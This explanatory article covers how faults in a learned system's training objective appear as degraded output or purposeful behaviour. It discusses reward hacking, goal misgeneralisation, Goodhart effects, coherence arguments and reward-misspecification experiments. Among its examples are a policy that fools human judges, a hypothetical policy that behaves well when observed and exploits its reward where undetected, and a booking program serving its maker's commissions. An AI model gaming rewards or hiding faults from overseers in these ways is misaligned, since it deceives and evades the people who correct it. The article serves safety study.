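# How failures of a learned system's objective show themselves: degraded output or purposeful behaviour

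## How an objective can fail and what the failure can look like

A learned system is a computer program that gets most of its behaviour from training rather than from rules a programmer wrote. An algorithm adjusts the program's internal numbers, called parameters, until the program scores well on a measure the designers chose. The measure may be poor or badly coded, or the system may score well for reasons the designers didn't foresee. Researchers disagree about what follows. In *The Hot Mess Theory of AI Misalignment*, Sohl-Dickstein (2023) distinguished AI systems that narrowly pursue the wrong goal from those whose actions serve no consistent goal. Much of the writing on AI risk concerns competent pursuit of a wrong goal, but he expected aimless failure to be more common in practice, with dangers like those of industrial accidents. The distinction also matters to safety engineers, because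 their standard methods mostly trace an accident to parts that stopped working, and a system that skilfully does the wrong job may have no such part.

### The terms of training

A *policy* is the rule a system uses to choose its actions. Given the current situation, it returns an action or a probability for each available action. For a chess program, the situation is the board position and the action is a move. For a large language model, a network that produces text, the situation is the text so far and the action is the next word or piece of a word.

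*Reinforcement learning* improves a policy by trial and error. The policy acts, a *reward function* gives the result a numerical score, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make actions that led to high scores more probable. A policy π assigns a probability π(*a* | *s*) to each action *a* in a situation *s*, and training searches for the π that maximizes the expected total reward, E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T].

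Some rewards are easy to write down. A program can check whether a chess game ended in a win or whether new code passes its tests. Nobody has a formula for a helpful answer, so developers show people several answers, record which ones they prefer, and train a separate network, called a *learned reward model*, to predict those preferences. Its predictions then stand in for human judgement in far more trials than people could score.

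*Fine-tuning* is further training of a network that has already learned general skills in a longer first stage, called pretraining. It may use rewards or more examples. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, fine-tuned GPT language models on 159 gigabytes of Python code. The result, Codex, solved 28.8 per cent of 164 short programming problems at the first attempt, while a GPT model of the same size solved none. Further fine-tuning on correctly written functions raised the figure to 37.7 per cent. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that gains in ability increasingly come from work that developers do after pretraining.

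In this field, *objective* can mean what training rewards (the training objective) or what the finished system acts to bring about (the learned goal), and the two do not necessarily match.

### Where a fault enters

An *objective fault* is any error in the reward function, in its code, or in the goal the system learned from it. Suppose a grower trains an automatic controller for a tomato greenhouse on a trial plot.

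The grower might reward the wrong thing. Weighing fruit is slow, so the grower bases the reward on the number of green pixels in a camera image. That number is a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for what the grower wants. The controller learns to apply a lot of nitrogen, which produces lush leaves but few tomatoes. This is *reward hacking*, in which the system raises the score without achieving what the grower meant the score to measure.

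Perhaps the grower picks a sound measure, the weight of ripe fruit minus the cost of water, but a programmer types a plus sign instead of a minus sign. The controller then earns reward for using water, so it floods the beds.

The fault can also arise in the learning, even when the measure and the code are both right. Suppose the fruit ripened best at 26 degrees in every season of training, so a controller that aimed for 26 degrees received as much reward as one that aimed for ripe fruit. If the grower then plants a variety that needs cooler air, a controller that learned to aim for 26 degrees will still hold the greenhouse there, as skilfully as before, while the fruit drops. Researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation*. The system keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues an unintended goal, although the training reward was correct. Researchers have produced this failure on purpose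 in small game worlds.

Learned reward models are prone to measuring the wrong thing, because they can learn to reward behaviour that fools the human judges. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes a policy trained with human feedback to grasp a ball with a claw. The policy learned to place the claw between the ball and the camera, which looked like a grasp, and the supervisors rewarded it.

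*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) splits a model's consistent error into two gaps, one between the model's average behaviour and the training objective, and one between the training objective and what the designers intended. The green pixels and the mistyped sign both create a gap between the training objective and the designers' intention. The controller that keeps the temperature at 26 degrees departs from the training objective once the new variety arrives. A controller that always waters an hour late because it never learned the timing also departs from it, so the split alone does not separate a wrong goal from a missing skill.

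### Wrong goal or missing skill

Chen and colleagues gave an early statement of the distinction in their Codex paper. Informally, they call a system misaligned if it is "capable" of a task that people want from it and "chooses" not to do it. A system that lacks the ability is just incompetent. They put both words in quotation marks and make them more precise in an appendix. A model counts as capable of a task if prompting, fine-tuning on far less data than pretraining used, or another method of drawing out latent ability gets it to perform the task. It also counts as capable if it succeeds at something else that requires that ability. A model is then misaligned if it outputs B where the user would prefer A, is capable of A, and is capable of distinguishing situations that call for A from those that call for B. Chen and colleagues offered these as sufficient conditions and acknowledged that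 the definition has problems.

To apply the test, they wrote one subtly buggy solution to each of 30 programming problems. Before each new problem, they showed Codex three correct solutions, three buggy ones, or none, and in some runs they added an instruction to write correct code even if the earlier code had bugs. Codex wrote worse code after buggy examples than after correct ones. The gap grew with the size of the model, and the instruction narrowed it only a little. The same model did better on the same problems after correct examples, so it evidently had the skill, though someone who saw only the output would have called it degraded. Training had rewarded Codex for continuing code in the style of its training data, not for helping a programmer.

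Two parts of the argument are weaker than the rest. First, Chen and colleagues assumed, without testing it, that they could easily fine-tune the model to detect the instruction. Second, buggy examples might leave a model unable to write good code after them, which would be a failure of robustness. Chen and colleagues thought this unlikely because the model was trained on public code, which contains many similar bugs. That reasoning is fair for common bugs such as off-by-one errors, but for inputs unlike anything in training, it would be much harder to tell whether a model was unable to perform well or was able to but didn't.

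The same issue arose over the work of Hägele and colleagues. *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, a critique on the web forum LessWrong, objected that consistent error from lack of ability differs from consistent error from propensity, roughly what a system tends to do when it could do otherwise. One of the researchers behind the “Hot Mess” paper replied that a lack of ability can itself cause a consistent tendency. That is true, so consistent errors alone do not show whether a system lacks the ability to do better. Further evidence could come from the Codex test, which checks whether a better prompt or a little fine-tuning brings out the right behaviour.

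When a system fails because its goal is wrong, treating the failure as a lack of skill can make it worse. Ngo and colleagues describe a policy that plans with a learned transition model, which predicts the next situation from the present one and an action, and a learned reward model, which scores the predicted situations. A more accurate transition model makes the policy less likely to blunder in new surroundings. But if the reward model is consistently biased, the same improvement makes the policy better at reaching the wrong outcome.

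Bad output can also come from outside the policy. *Serving software* loads a finished model onto machines, passes it users' requests and turns its probabilities into words. Suppose an update to this software cuts off the first page of every long document. Answers about long documents suddenly get worse, although the model's parameters have not changed. Running the same parameters on the old software fixes the problem, which it would not do if the cause were a wrong learned goal, because that goal would be stored in the parameters.

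### What an observer may see

Where a fault enters the objective does not determine how it will show in the system's behaviour. *Degraded output* is behaviour that gets worse without serving any identifiable goal. A controller that learned from a muddled reward might open and shut the greenhouse vents haphazardly, and act differently the next time the weather is the same.

A *systematic error* is the same mistake repeated, and it need not serve a goal either. If the reward code leaves out the northern bed, the controller may leave that bed dry every day. If someone then waters the bed by hand, the controller does nothing to undo it, because it was never working to keep the bed dry.

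*Purposeful behaviour* is competent, serves one goal across varied situations and adapts to obstacles. For example, the controller that holds 26 degrees turns up the heating when somebody props the door open. Bengio and colleagues similarly divide AI malfunctions into reliability challenges and loss of control.

A fault often causes no visible change. Throughout its training, the controller that aimed at 26 degrees earned as much reward as one with the intended goal would have. Ngo and colleagues describe how a more capable policy might hide a fault. It could reason about its own training, behave as intended most of the time, and exploit a flaw in the reward only where it predicted that nobody would detect it. Sohl-Dickstein thought aimless failure was better in this respect because he expected it to be obvious at every stage of development, whereas a system with a slightly wrong goal may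 seem cooperative until the difference matters. If he is right, good behaviour in testing is decent evidence that a system is not aimless, but rather weak evidence that it has not learned a wrong goal.

### Signs of purpose

Behaviour looks purposeful when it persists, adapts to obstacles, and reaches the same end in several ways. Persistence alone is weak evidence of a goal, since a household thermostat also keeps heating while the door is open. The evidence is stronger if a greenhouse controller responds to a broken heater by shutting the vents, lowering the screens at dusk and delaying watering until the tank has warmed, because these actions have little in common except their effect on the temperature.

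*The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) identifies the way goals combine with knowledge of the world as perhaps the hallmark of goal-directed behaviour. In its example, a rat sometimes has the goal of reaching a big cheese and a small blue one, and at other times the big cheese and a small pink one. If the rat then has the goal of reaching all three, averaging its two old routes is not enough, because the averaged path may pass between the small cheeses and miss both. The rat can work out a new route if it acts on the goal, but not if it only blends old habits.

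Evaluators have begun to grade such signs. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a collection of tests and measures, lists resilience and adaptation among the components of goal-directed behaviour. On its persistence scale, a system scores 0 if it abandons tasks immediately and 1 if it keeps going for two or three steps. It also describes a protocol by Chiappetta and Mahari that checks whether a goal stays stable under ambiguity and deliberate attempts to redirect the system.

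Even strong signs that a system has a goal may not show what the goal is. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) distinguishes behavioural tests from mechanistic ones, which look for goals in a network's internal activity, and questions the assumptions behind both. In one of its examples, a tennis player who wins quickly and by a wide margin may have been trying to win, to win by a wide margin or to finish quickly. To tell which, an observer would need to see matches in which those aims conflict.

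### Three meanings of "coherent"

A good deal of the argument about aimless and purposeful failure turns on the word *coherent*, which people use in at least three senses.

Coherence can mean that a system gives the same result across repeated runs. Hägele and colleagues use this sense in their measure "error-incoherence", which is the share of a model's error that comes from variation between runs. In a reply to *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, a member of the team accepted that the word alone had confused readers and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as more precise.

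It can also mean consistency within one run. *Two Failures of Self-Consistency in the Multi-Step Reasoning of LLMs* proposes checking this by replacing one step of a multi-step problem with the model's own answer to that step and seeing whether the final answer stays the same.

Finally, it can mean effective pursuit of an end. Sohl-Dickstein used a similar sense when he asked raters how well they could explain an entity's behaviour as the pursuit of a single fixed goal. Among the raters who ranked his 60 machines, organisms, people and institutions, those judging intelligence largely agreed, while those judging coherence often did not, so they may well have understood the question differently. He also noted that a more single-minded entity can be less effective. On his rough account, effective capability is total capability multiplied by the fraction that the entity applies coherently. An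 entity that coherently applies half of its 100 units of capability therefore has an effective capability of 50, while one that applies nine tenths of its 20 units has only 18.

Three hypothetical programs each book flights for a customer who wants the cheapest fare to Oslo. The first returns the same flight to Lisbon whatever anybody types. It doesn't reason or pursue a goal, but its results never vary, and the researcher who replied on LessWrong agreed that a broken model with one fixed answer counts as coherent by the paper's measure. The second misreads the travel date differently on every run and then plans faultlessly from the wrong date, so each run makes sense by itself but the customer gets nothing useful. The third contradicts its own notes, drops plans halfway and picks a different flight each time, but every flight it picks pays a commission to the program's maker, and when one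 paying airline sells out, it finds another. Its bookings would look scattered to anyone who compared only the flights, but comparing the commissions would show that they all serve one goal.

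## What theory predicts about a competent system with a wrong objective

Theoretical predictions are clearest for a system that stores its knowledge of the world separately from its goal, because an engineer can then improve the knowledge without changing the goal. Ngo and colleagues give the example of PlaNet, which Hafner and colleagues described in 2018. PlaNet has a learned transition model, a learned reward model, and a third model that estimates the present situation from past observations and actions. At every step it generates many sequences of actions, predicts where each would lead, adds up the predicted rewards, and moves its plan towards the sequences with the highest totals.

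Ngo and colleagues define a policy as having an internally represented goal if it regularly picks actions by predicting which ones lead to a favoured set of outcomes. The reward model can represent such a goal in a program like PlaNet. An error in the reward model then gives the program a wrong goal, while an error in the transition model makes it less skilled.

### Better planning towards the wrong target

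Suppose a warehouse robot plans using a reward model and a transition model. The reward model gives the highest score to leaving a parcel in bay 7, although the parcel belongs in bay 4. To reach bay 7, the robot must take ten correct turns, and one wrong turn leaves it lost. If the transition model gets each turn right 80 per cent of the time, the robot reaches bay 7 with probability 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent. If engineers improve the transition model until it gets each turn right 99 per cent of the time, this probability rises to 0.99¹⁰, or about 90 per cent.

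The two robots have the same fault in their reward model. The first scatters parcels around the building, and a supervisor would probably call its output degraded, but the second delivers almost everything to the same wrong bay.

Whether the improvement makes things worse depends on how much harm each kind of failure does. If a lost parcel costs £20 and a parcel in bay 7 costs £100 because bay 7 ships overseas, the average cost per trip rises from about £29 to £92. If the two costs are swapped, it falls from about £91 to £28. So the argument holds only if reaching the wrong target does more harm than getting lost on the way. That seems true of a system whose wrong goal involves acquiring money or access, but it is less obviously true of a robot near a crowded walkway.

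The arithmetic also assumes that the robot cannot recover from a mistake. If it notices each wrong turn and gets one more try, an accuracy of 80 per cent per attempt becomes 96 per cent per turn, and it reaches bay 7 on 66 per cent of trips. Longer routes make arrival less likely. A robot with 99 per cent accuracy per turn completes a 100-turn route on only 37 per cent of trips, and it needs 99.9 per cent accuracy to raise that to 90 per cent. A fairly skilled system with a wrong goal could therefore still fail in a scattered way on long tasks, at least until it becomes accurate enough to complete them reliably.

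It is less clear that most trained networks separate knowledge from goal. A *model-free* policy is usually a single network with no distinct transition model or reward model. Ngo and colleagues think such a network could still represent predictions, plans and goals implicitly, but they say it is an open question how far existing networks do so. As suggestive evidence, they cite a 2019 finding by Freeman and colleagues that networks trained only to drive a simulated racing car had also learned to predict the results of their actions. They also cite von Oswald and colleagues, who later found an internal objective and a simple procedure for optimising it in transformers, the kind of network behind language models. Hägele and colleagues, by contrast, regard language models as dynamical systems rather than optimisers. If knowledge and goal share parameters, training that improves a system's skill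 may also change its goal, and the arithmetic for the robot no longer applies directly.

Ngo and colleagues expect planning to become more common because it uses limited data efficiently and matters for tasks with long time horizons. Their rule of thumb for predicting which goals a planner will learn is that, other things being equal, a policy is more likely to learn goals that correlate more consistently with reward. If human supervisors hold the same false beliefs across many tasks, a policy may learn to be convincing rather than truthful, because that earns more reward. Supervisors' random mistakes give a policy no such pattern to learn. On this view, a consistent fault in the training objective is more likely than a random one to lead to purposeful behaviour.

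### A score made of value and error

The robot's reward model had one definite wrong target. More often a reward model is partly right, and its score mixes what people want with some error. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write this as

U = V + X,

where U is the score, V is the true value of an output and X is the error. Their title refers to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target. They asked whether the usual precaution against a faulty reward model works.

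The precaution is to penalise a policy for straying from the base model, the network as it was before this stage of training. The reward model learned from outputs like the base model's, so its scores should be most reliable for similar outputs. Developers measure the distance with the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence. For two probability distributions P and Q it is

D_KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x) / Q(x)).

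Here x runs over the possible outputs, Q(x) is the base model's probability of producing x, and P(x) is the new policy's. The divergence is zero if the two distributions are identical, and it grows when the new policy often produces outputs that the base model rarely would. Suppose the base model ends one answer in a thousand with a compliment and the new policy does so in half of its answers. If nothing else changes, the divergence is about 2.8 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms.

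Training then searches for the policy that maximises the expected score minus the penalty, E[U] − β D_KL. β sets the weight of the penalty for moving away from the base model, so a small β lets the policy move a long way.

In the benign case, V and X are independent and normally distributed. Suppose V has a variance of 1 and X a variance of 4. The best policy under the penalty multiplies the base model's probability of each output by e^(U/β), then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. This raises the average true value by 1/β and the average error by 4/β. With β at 0.5, the score rises by 10, of which 2 is true value and 8 is error. Although most of the gain is error, the true value keeps rising as developers lower β. Kwa and colleagues give a more general theorem in which the true value grows without limit as β approaches zero, provided that V and X are independent, both have light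 tails, and V has no upper bound.

### Light and heavy tails

The tail of a distribution is the probability of values above some high level x. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if this probability shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows (formally, if e^(tx) · Pr(X > x) goes to infinity for every t > 0). Otherwise it is light-tailed. People's heights have a light tail, since nobody is ten times as tall as average. Financial returns have a heavy tail, so a single day can outweigh years of ordinary trading.

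Kwa and colleagues prove that if the base model's scores have a heavy tail, some policy has an arbitrarily high average score and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base model. Their proof constructs a policy that raises the total probability of scores above a high threshold t to c/t, where c is a constant. Because these scores are all at least t, they add at least about c to the average, however high t is. As t rises, the policy produces such outputs less often, and under a heavy tail the divergence shrinks towards zero.

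Suppose the chance that a base policy's output scores above x is 1/x³, and a new policy exceeds a threshold t with probability 10/t. With a threshold of 1,000, the new policy produces an extreme output 1 per cent of the time. Its average score is about 15 higher, and its KL divergence from the base policy is 0.15 nats. With a threshold of a million, it produces an extreme output once in 100,000 times. The average still rises by about 15, but the divergence falls to 0.0003 nats. If the chance of exceeding x is instead e^(−x), a light tail, the average rises by 10 and the divergence is about 10 nats at either threshold, so making extreme outputs rarer does not reduce the divergence.

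The construction also works for language models, because each new word is simply added to the text so far and the reward depends only on the finished text. If the error has a heavy tail and the true value has a light one, such a small departure from the base model can barely change the average true value. The policy then gets an enormous score but is no more useful than the base model. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, and this part of their argument holds even if the error and the true value are not independent.

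They proved that such policies exist, but not that training will find one. With a fixed penalty weight β, they thought it more likely that the score and the divergence would both grow, possibly along with the true value. They were more worried about the common practice of holding the divergence near a set level. In their toy model, a policy can adjust the quality of its answers, how often it exploits the reward model and how extreme the exploits are. Once the score is high, giving up some quality to make room for more extreme exploits raises the score more than exploiting less often does. Developers can rule out catastrophic Goodhart by capping the reward, but a cap can create another fault. For example, a trading program with capped rewards has no incentive to take huge gains or losses into account.

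The result does not depend on the divergence penalty. Kwa and colleagues also studied a simpler kind of optimisation that keeps only outputs scoring above a threshold and then raises the threshold. If V and X are independent and the tail of X is sufficiently heavier than that of V, the average true value falls back to its starting level. If the tail of X shrinks faster than every exponential and V has no upper bound, the average true value grows without limit.

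### When error depends on value

The reassuring result assumes that the error is independent of the true value, and Kwa and colleagues thought that real reward models violate this assumption. Their counterexample is a reward model that scores mediocre answers noisily and all other answers exactly. The true value V is normal with variance 1. The error X is normal with variance 4 when V lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. Every tail is light, and the error averages zero at each level of quality. But as the score threshold for selection rises, mediocre answers with large positive errors become far more common above it than excellent answers scored exactly, so nearly all the selected answers are mediocre. Kwa and colleagues give 0 as the limit of the average true value. On the distributions they specify, it should be 1, because answers at the top of the noisy range need the least error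 to pass the threshold. With either limit, the average true value stops growing as the threshold rises.

They then examined two open reward models to see which case applied. They scored 30,000 random sequences of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words) with each model, and 16,000 shorter texts from the language model Llama 7B-chat with the larger one, Starling 7B-alpha. The scores looked light-tailed, apart from an ambiguous result for Starling on the random sequences. They also searched for texts that Starling would score unusually highly. A policy that used the best of these texts 1 per cent of the time would diverge from Llama by 13.35 nats and gain only about 0.02 in average reward, so it would be a poor way to exploit the reward model.

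This is fairly good evidence about those two models on ordinary text, but weaker evidence about the error, because Kwa and colleagues measured U rather than the error X, and no search can cover the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences. Gao and colleagues had earlier measured a fall in true value under heavy optimisation, which light-tailed, independent error would not produce. Kwa and colleagues think the fall occurred because error and value are dependent.

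If the error is light-tailed and independent of value, the outputs improve by less than the score suggests. If it is light-tailed but depends on value, quality may stall or fall across a large share of outputs, so ordinary sampling should catch it. If it is heavy-tailed, a policy can match the base model almost all the time and produce an extreme output once in 100,000 times, as in the numerical case. A tester who read 1,000 outputs would have about a 1 per cent chance of seeing one.

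The mathematics does not determine what the extreme output would be. It might be nonsense that happens to score well, or a fluent lie that took some planning.

### The argument from consistent preferences

According to an older argument, competence leads directly to purpose, in that the more capable an agent is, the more it will behave as if it were maximising one consistent quantity. Writers on the subject call this *coherence*, meaning consistency among preferences.

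The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* defines the expected utility of an act A as EU(A) = Σ P_A(o) U(o), the sum of each possible outcome's utility multiplied by its probability if one does A. Suppose staying dry without an umbrella is worth 10, staying dry with one is worth 5, and getting wet is worth 0. If the chance of rain is 30 per cent, leaving the umbrella at home has an expected utility of 7 and taking it has 5. At 60 per cent, the expected utility of leaving it falls to 4, so taking it is better.

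Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) argues that agents whose choices don't fit consistent utilities end up hurting themselves. Its first example is a diner who prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. The diner is about to receive a mushroom slice and pays a penny to swap it for pineapple. The diner then swaps pineapple for onion, and onion for mushroom, at no charge, and ends up with the original slice and a penny less. Philosophers call such a sequence of trades a *money pump*. The diner has followed a *dominated strategy*, meaning that another strategy (here, refusing every trade) would have been better in some respect and worse in none.

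The essay derives numbers from the same idea. A hospital administrator wants only to save as many lives as possible with a fixed budget. If he pays $1,000,000 for a transplant that saves one person and turns down a $100,000 dialysis machine that would save three, he could save more people by moving the money. Leaving aside options too large for the budget, his choices avoid this kind of waste only if they fit some consistent price for a life, whether or not he thinks of one. Yudkowsky concedes that perfect consistency usually takes too much computation. He adds that a powerful machine whose waste was too subtle for people to notice would still look consistent to them.

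This suggests that a capable system with a wrong learned goal would pursue it efficiently, without the contradictions that make failures look aimless. But the theorems behind the argument prove something narrower. In the best known, from von Neumann and Morgenstern, an agent ranks lotteries, which are lists of outcomes with probabilities. Its rankings match the expected values of some utility function if and only if they satisfy four conditions:

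- *Completeness*: of any two lotteries, the agent ranks at least one as no worse than the other.
- *Transitivity*: if X is at least as good as Y, and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
- *Independence*: if X is better than Y, then mixing each with the same chance of a third lottery Z does not change the order.
- *Continuity*: if X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, then some mixture of X and Z is better than Y, and another is worse.

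The theorem does not cover money pumps or dominated strategies, so showing that an agent that does not waste resources maximises expected utility takes a separate argument for each of its conditions.

Even the pizza example depends on the diner not looking ahead. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* presents a similar sequence as a tree of choices in which each swap costs a penny. Someone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. They start with C and can swap to B, then to A, then back to C. If they look ahead, they see that after taking A they would pay to return to C. They prefer B to C, so they stop at B, having paid one penny for something they wanted. Their preferences are still circular, but they don't pay to end up back where they started.

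### Whether any behaviour fits

Rohin Shah raised a different problem in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, which is that any policy perfectly maximises some utility function. One such function is U(h, *a*), where h is everything that has happened so far. It equals 1 if the policy would take action *a* after h, and 0 otherwise, so the policy earns the maximum at every step. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) points out that the same holds for an "agent" that does nothing. It also holds for a greenhouse controller that opens and shuts its vents haphazardly, since a utility function can give the top score to exactly the sequence of openings and closings that occurred. So if utility can depend on whole histories, maximising a utility function does not distinguish purposeful behaviour from degraded output.

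Shah argued only that a system's intelligence is not enough to show that it pursues goals. In that essay, he didn't dispute the separate claim that people are likely to build goal-directed systems.

Defenders reply that the argument was never about utility functions of that kind. Wentworth and Lorell, in *a simple toy coherence theorem*, consider a world in which an action taken in a given state always has the same result and only the final state has value. Imagine a robot that can move between any of three bays at each step but always stays where it is. If it starts in bay 1, it could have ended in bay 2 or 3, so staying is the best policy only if bay 1 is at least as good as the others. The same is true of bays 2 and 3, so all three must be equally good. If any final bay is better than another, always staying put is not the best policy.

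The general proof works backwards from the end. The value of a state is the value of the best state reachable at the next step. If a policy sometimes picks A when B was available and at other times picks B when A was available, it can be optimal only if A and B lead to equally good endings. If these equalities connect every possible ending, all endings have the same value. The proof doesn't rely on a money-pump argument, and it extends to policies that are only approximately optimal.

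This answers Shah's construction for a system that cares about distant results. But the theorem leaves out uncertainty about the present state, and Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that the proof fails when it is added. Passing the test is also rather weak evidence of purpose, because the test is easy to pass. A robot that reliably avoids one bay in a hundred and wanders inconsistently among the other 99 is optimal for a scale that ranks that bay below the rest.

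The theorem also assumes that the system has preferences about the final state, which needs separate support. Defenders often argue that training produces these preferences, since an algorithm that scores late results will penalize a policy that goes round in circles. That is plausible for a system whose training rewards only results. *Absolutist AI* (2023) discusses a training regime that doesn't reward only results, and objects that coherence arguments assume a reward function that responds only to the value of outcomes.

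In another reply, *comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed*, Ronny Fernandez grants that Shah's argument is technically sound but thinks that a system's behaviour will look goal-directed when it is useful to model the system as a maximiser. Shah's utility function for the haphazard vents is just a list of everything the controller does, so nobody could use it to predict a case that is not on the list. But the description "it keeps the greenhouse at 26 degrees" predicts what a controller with that aim will do in thousands of cases, including ones nobody has seen. This seems the most useful of the replies because it turns an argument about definitions into something people can measure.

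### Options that an agent cannot compare

The philosopher Elliott Thornley argued in 2023 that none of the theorems people cite shows that an agent must maximise expected utility to avoid dominated strategies. The most doubtful condition for expected utility maximisation is completeness, because an agent may fail to rank two options without regarding them as equally good.

A program that books trains might rank one train above another only if it is at least as good on both time and price and better on one of them. Train A takes three hours and costs £40, and train B takes five hours and costs £25, so the program ranks neither above the other. If it ranked them as equally good, cutting £1 from the price of A would make it rank A above B. It doesn't, because A would still be faster and more expensive. The program has a gap in its preferences, so no single utility function represents them.

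If the program starts with A and is offered B, and then the same seat on A for £42, it might accept both offers and pay £2 for nothing, because it ranks neither offer below what it holds. But its preferences don't require it to accept. It can refuse any option that is worse than one it has already turned down. Under that rule it refuses the £42 seat and never has to act against its own rankings. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* reports that Petersen worked out a formal rule in 2023 that protects agents with incomplete preferences from money pumps.

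Gustafsson, whose 2022 book gives the most extensive version of the money-pump arguments, defends completeness and then relies on it to argue for the other conditions. His case depends on the principle that only the options still ahead matter to whether a choice is rational, which rules out considering what one has turned down. That may be a good principle of rationality, but it is much weaker as a prediction about trained systems, since a system with a record of its past choices could easily follow the train program's rule. *Absolutist AI* likewise concludes that agents with incomplete preferences may follow dominated strategies but don't have to.

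The defenders also reply that Yudkowsky's essay describes coherence theorems loosely, as a family of results that link avoiding some kind of self-defeating behaviour to some kind of consistency, and that such theorems plainly exist by that standard. Wentworth and Lorell add that every system has *revealed preferences*, which an observer can infer from its choices, whatever other preferences it may have. The train program, for example, does book one train or the other. But its bookings may depend on what it saw earlier, and Wentworth and Lorell's toy theorem covers only policies with no memory beyond the current state.

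Incomplete preferences can also introduce a fault into a system's objective. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) points out that developers usually make people choose between two answers without letting them say that they can't compare them. A fully rational person's choices may then look erratic. A reward model trained on such data could learn an exchange rate between, say, kindness and accuracy that none of those people hold, and a policy trained on that model could apply the rate quite consistently.

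Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argued against Shah that coherence arguments favour goal-directedness even though they don't guarantee it. A system that notices it is wasting resources by its own standards has a reason to stop. How strong that force is remains uncertain. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* cites an argument by Bales that behaving as an expected-utility maximiser can have large drawbacks and limited benefits. For example, an agent that finds the best order for ten errands by checking every possible order has 3,628,800 to check, and a decent order found quickly may serve it better.

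### What the arguments predict and how to test it

Together, the arguments predict purposeful failure when the fault in training is consistent, the system chooses actions for their long-term results, and its skill is high relative to the length of the task. If the system has little skill, the robot calculation predicts scattered failure even though the goal is wrong. If the system does not choose actions for their results, the arguments from preferences give no reason to expect purposeful failure.

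Researchers can test the prediction about skill by giving the same faulty reward to systems of different ability and counting how often each reaches the wrong target or ends up somewhere else. They would also need to vary task length, because a skilled system on a long task may fail much like a clumsy one on a short task. Confirming that the learned goal stayed the same as skill increased would be harder. Researchers can check whether a system is acting for a result by blocking its usual route and seeing whether it finds another.

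The assumptions about reward error are only partly testable. People can carefully judge a sample of high-scoring outputs, and the gap between their judgements and the scores gives an estimate of how error depends on value. But sampling almost never reaches the outputs that would show whether the error distribution has a heavy tail.

An experimenter can test a model's preferences by offering it a series of choices, looking for cycles, and slightly improving one option to tell indifference from a gap in the preferences. Repeating this across models of increasing ability would show whether dominated choices become rarer. An experiment can also test whether a short description of a goal predicts a system's choices in new situations better than a record of its past choices does. No experiment can test Shah's claim that any behaviour fits some utility function, because the claim is true by construction.

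## Experiments that train systems on a faulty or ambiguous reward

Researchers have trained many systems on a wrong or ambiguous reward, sometimes on purpose and sometimes by mistake. The best-known experiments date from 2016 to 2022 and used networks much smaller than today's. They show which failures can happen, but they are poor evidence of how often those failures happen now. Later studies repeated some of these experiments, changed the training to prevent the failure, or looked for similar faults in language models.

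### Game agents and simulators

*Faulty reward functions in the wild* (OpenAI, 2016) describes an agent trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most people take the aim to be finishing the race quickly, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route. OpenAI used the score as the reward, assuming that it would reflect performance in the race. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing its laps to hit them just as they reappeared. The boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the course, yet it scored on average 20 per cent more than human players.

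The agent might have looked broken to someone watching the race, even though its score was excellent. The timing of its laps suggests purposeful behaviour. But OpenAI did not report testing it with the lagoon closed or the targets moved, so the agent may have learned one high-scoring loop rather than a general ability to seek points.

DeepMind (2020) explained that the boat's circling was the best available policy for that reward. The points were a *shaping reward*, which is given to an agent for steps toward a result. Shaping can change which policy is best unless it is *potential-based*, meaning that the designer assigns a value to every situation and bases the shaping reward only on changes in that value. If the value were the distance covered along the course, the boat would gain points by going forward and lose them by going back. A full circle would then add no points overall, ignoring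 any discount for later rewards.

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt wrote nine faulty rewards for four simulators and trained policies on them. They scored each policy on a separate "true" reward that they did not use in training. For each fault, they varied the size of the network by a factor of 100 to 10,000 to see whether more capable policies did worse.

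| Simulator | Fault in the proxy | True reward fell? | Abrupt change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalty for acceleration too small | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalty for changing lanes too small | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed in place of journey time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near a merge | Yes | Yes |
| Epidemic | Cost to health too small | No | No |
| Epidemic | Political cost left out | Yes | Yes |
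| Riverraid (Atari game) | Smooth movement given too little weight | No | No |
| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting added | No | No |
| Insulin treatment | Health risk in place of cost | Yes | No |

In one traffic simulation, cars join a highway from a slip road. The true objective rewards short journeys, but the proxy rewards a high average speed. Smaller networks let the cars they controlled merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger networks stopped those cars on the slip road, leaving their passengers stuck. Stopping a car can raise the average speed. For example, 21 cars might average 22 metres per second when one of them merges. If that car stops instead and the other 20 drive at 25, the average rises to 23.8.

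Pan and colleagues call a sudden shift of this kind a *phase transition*. They compared separately trained networks, so the shift occurs between one network size and the next. An engineer who tested the smaller networks and extended the trend would not have predicted it.

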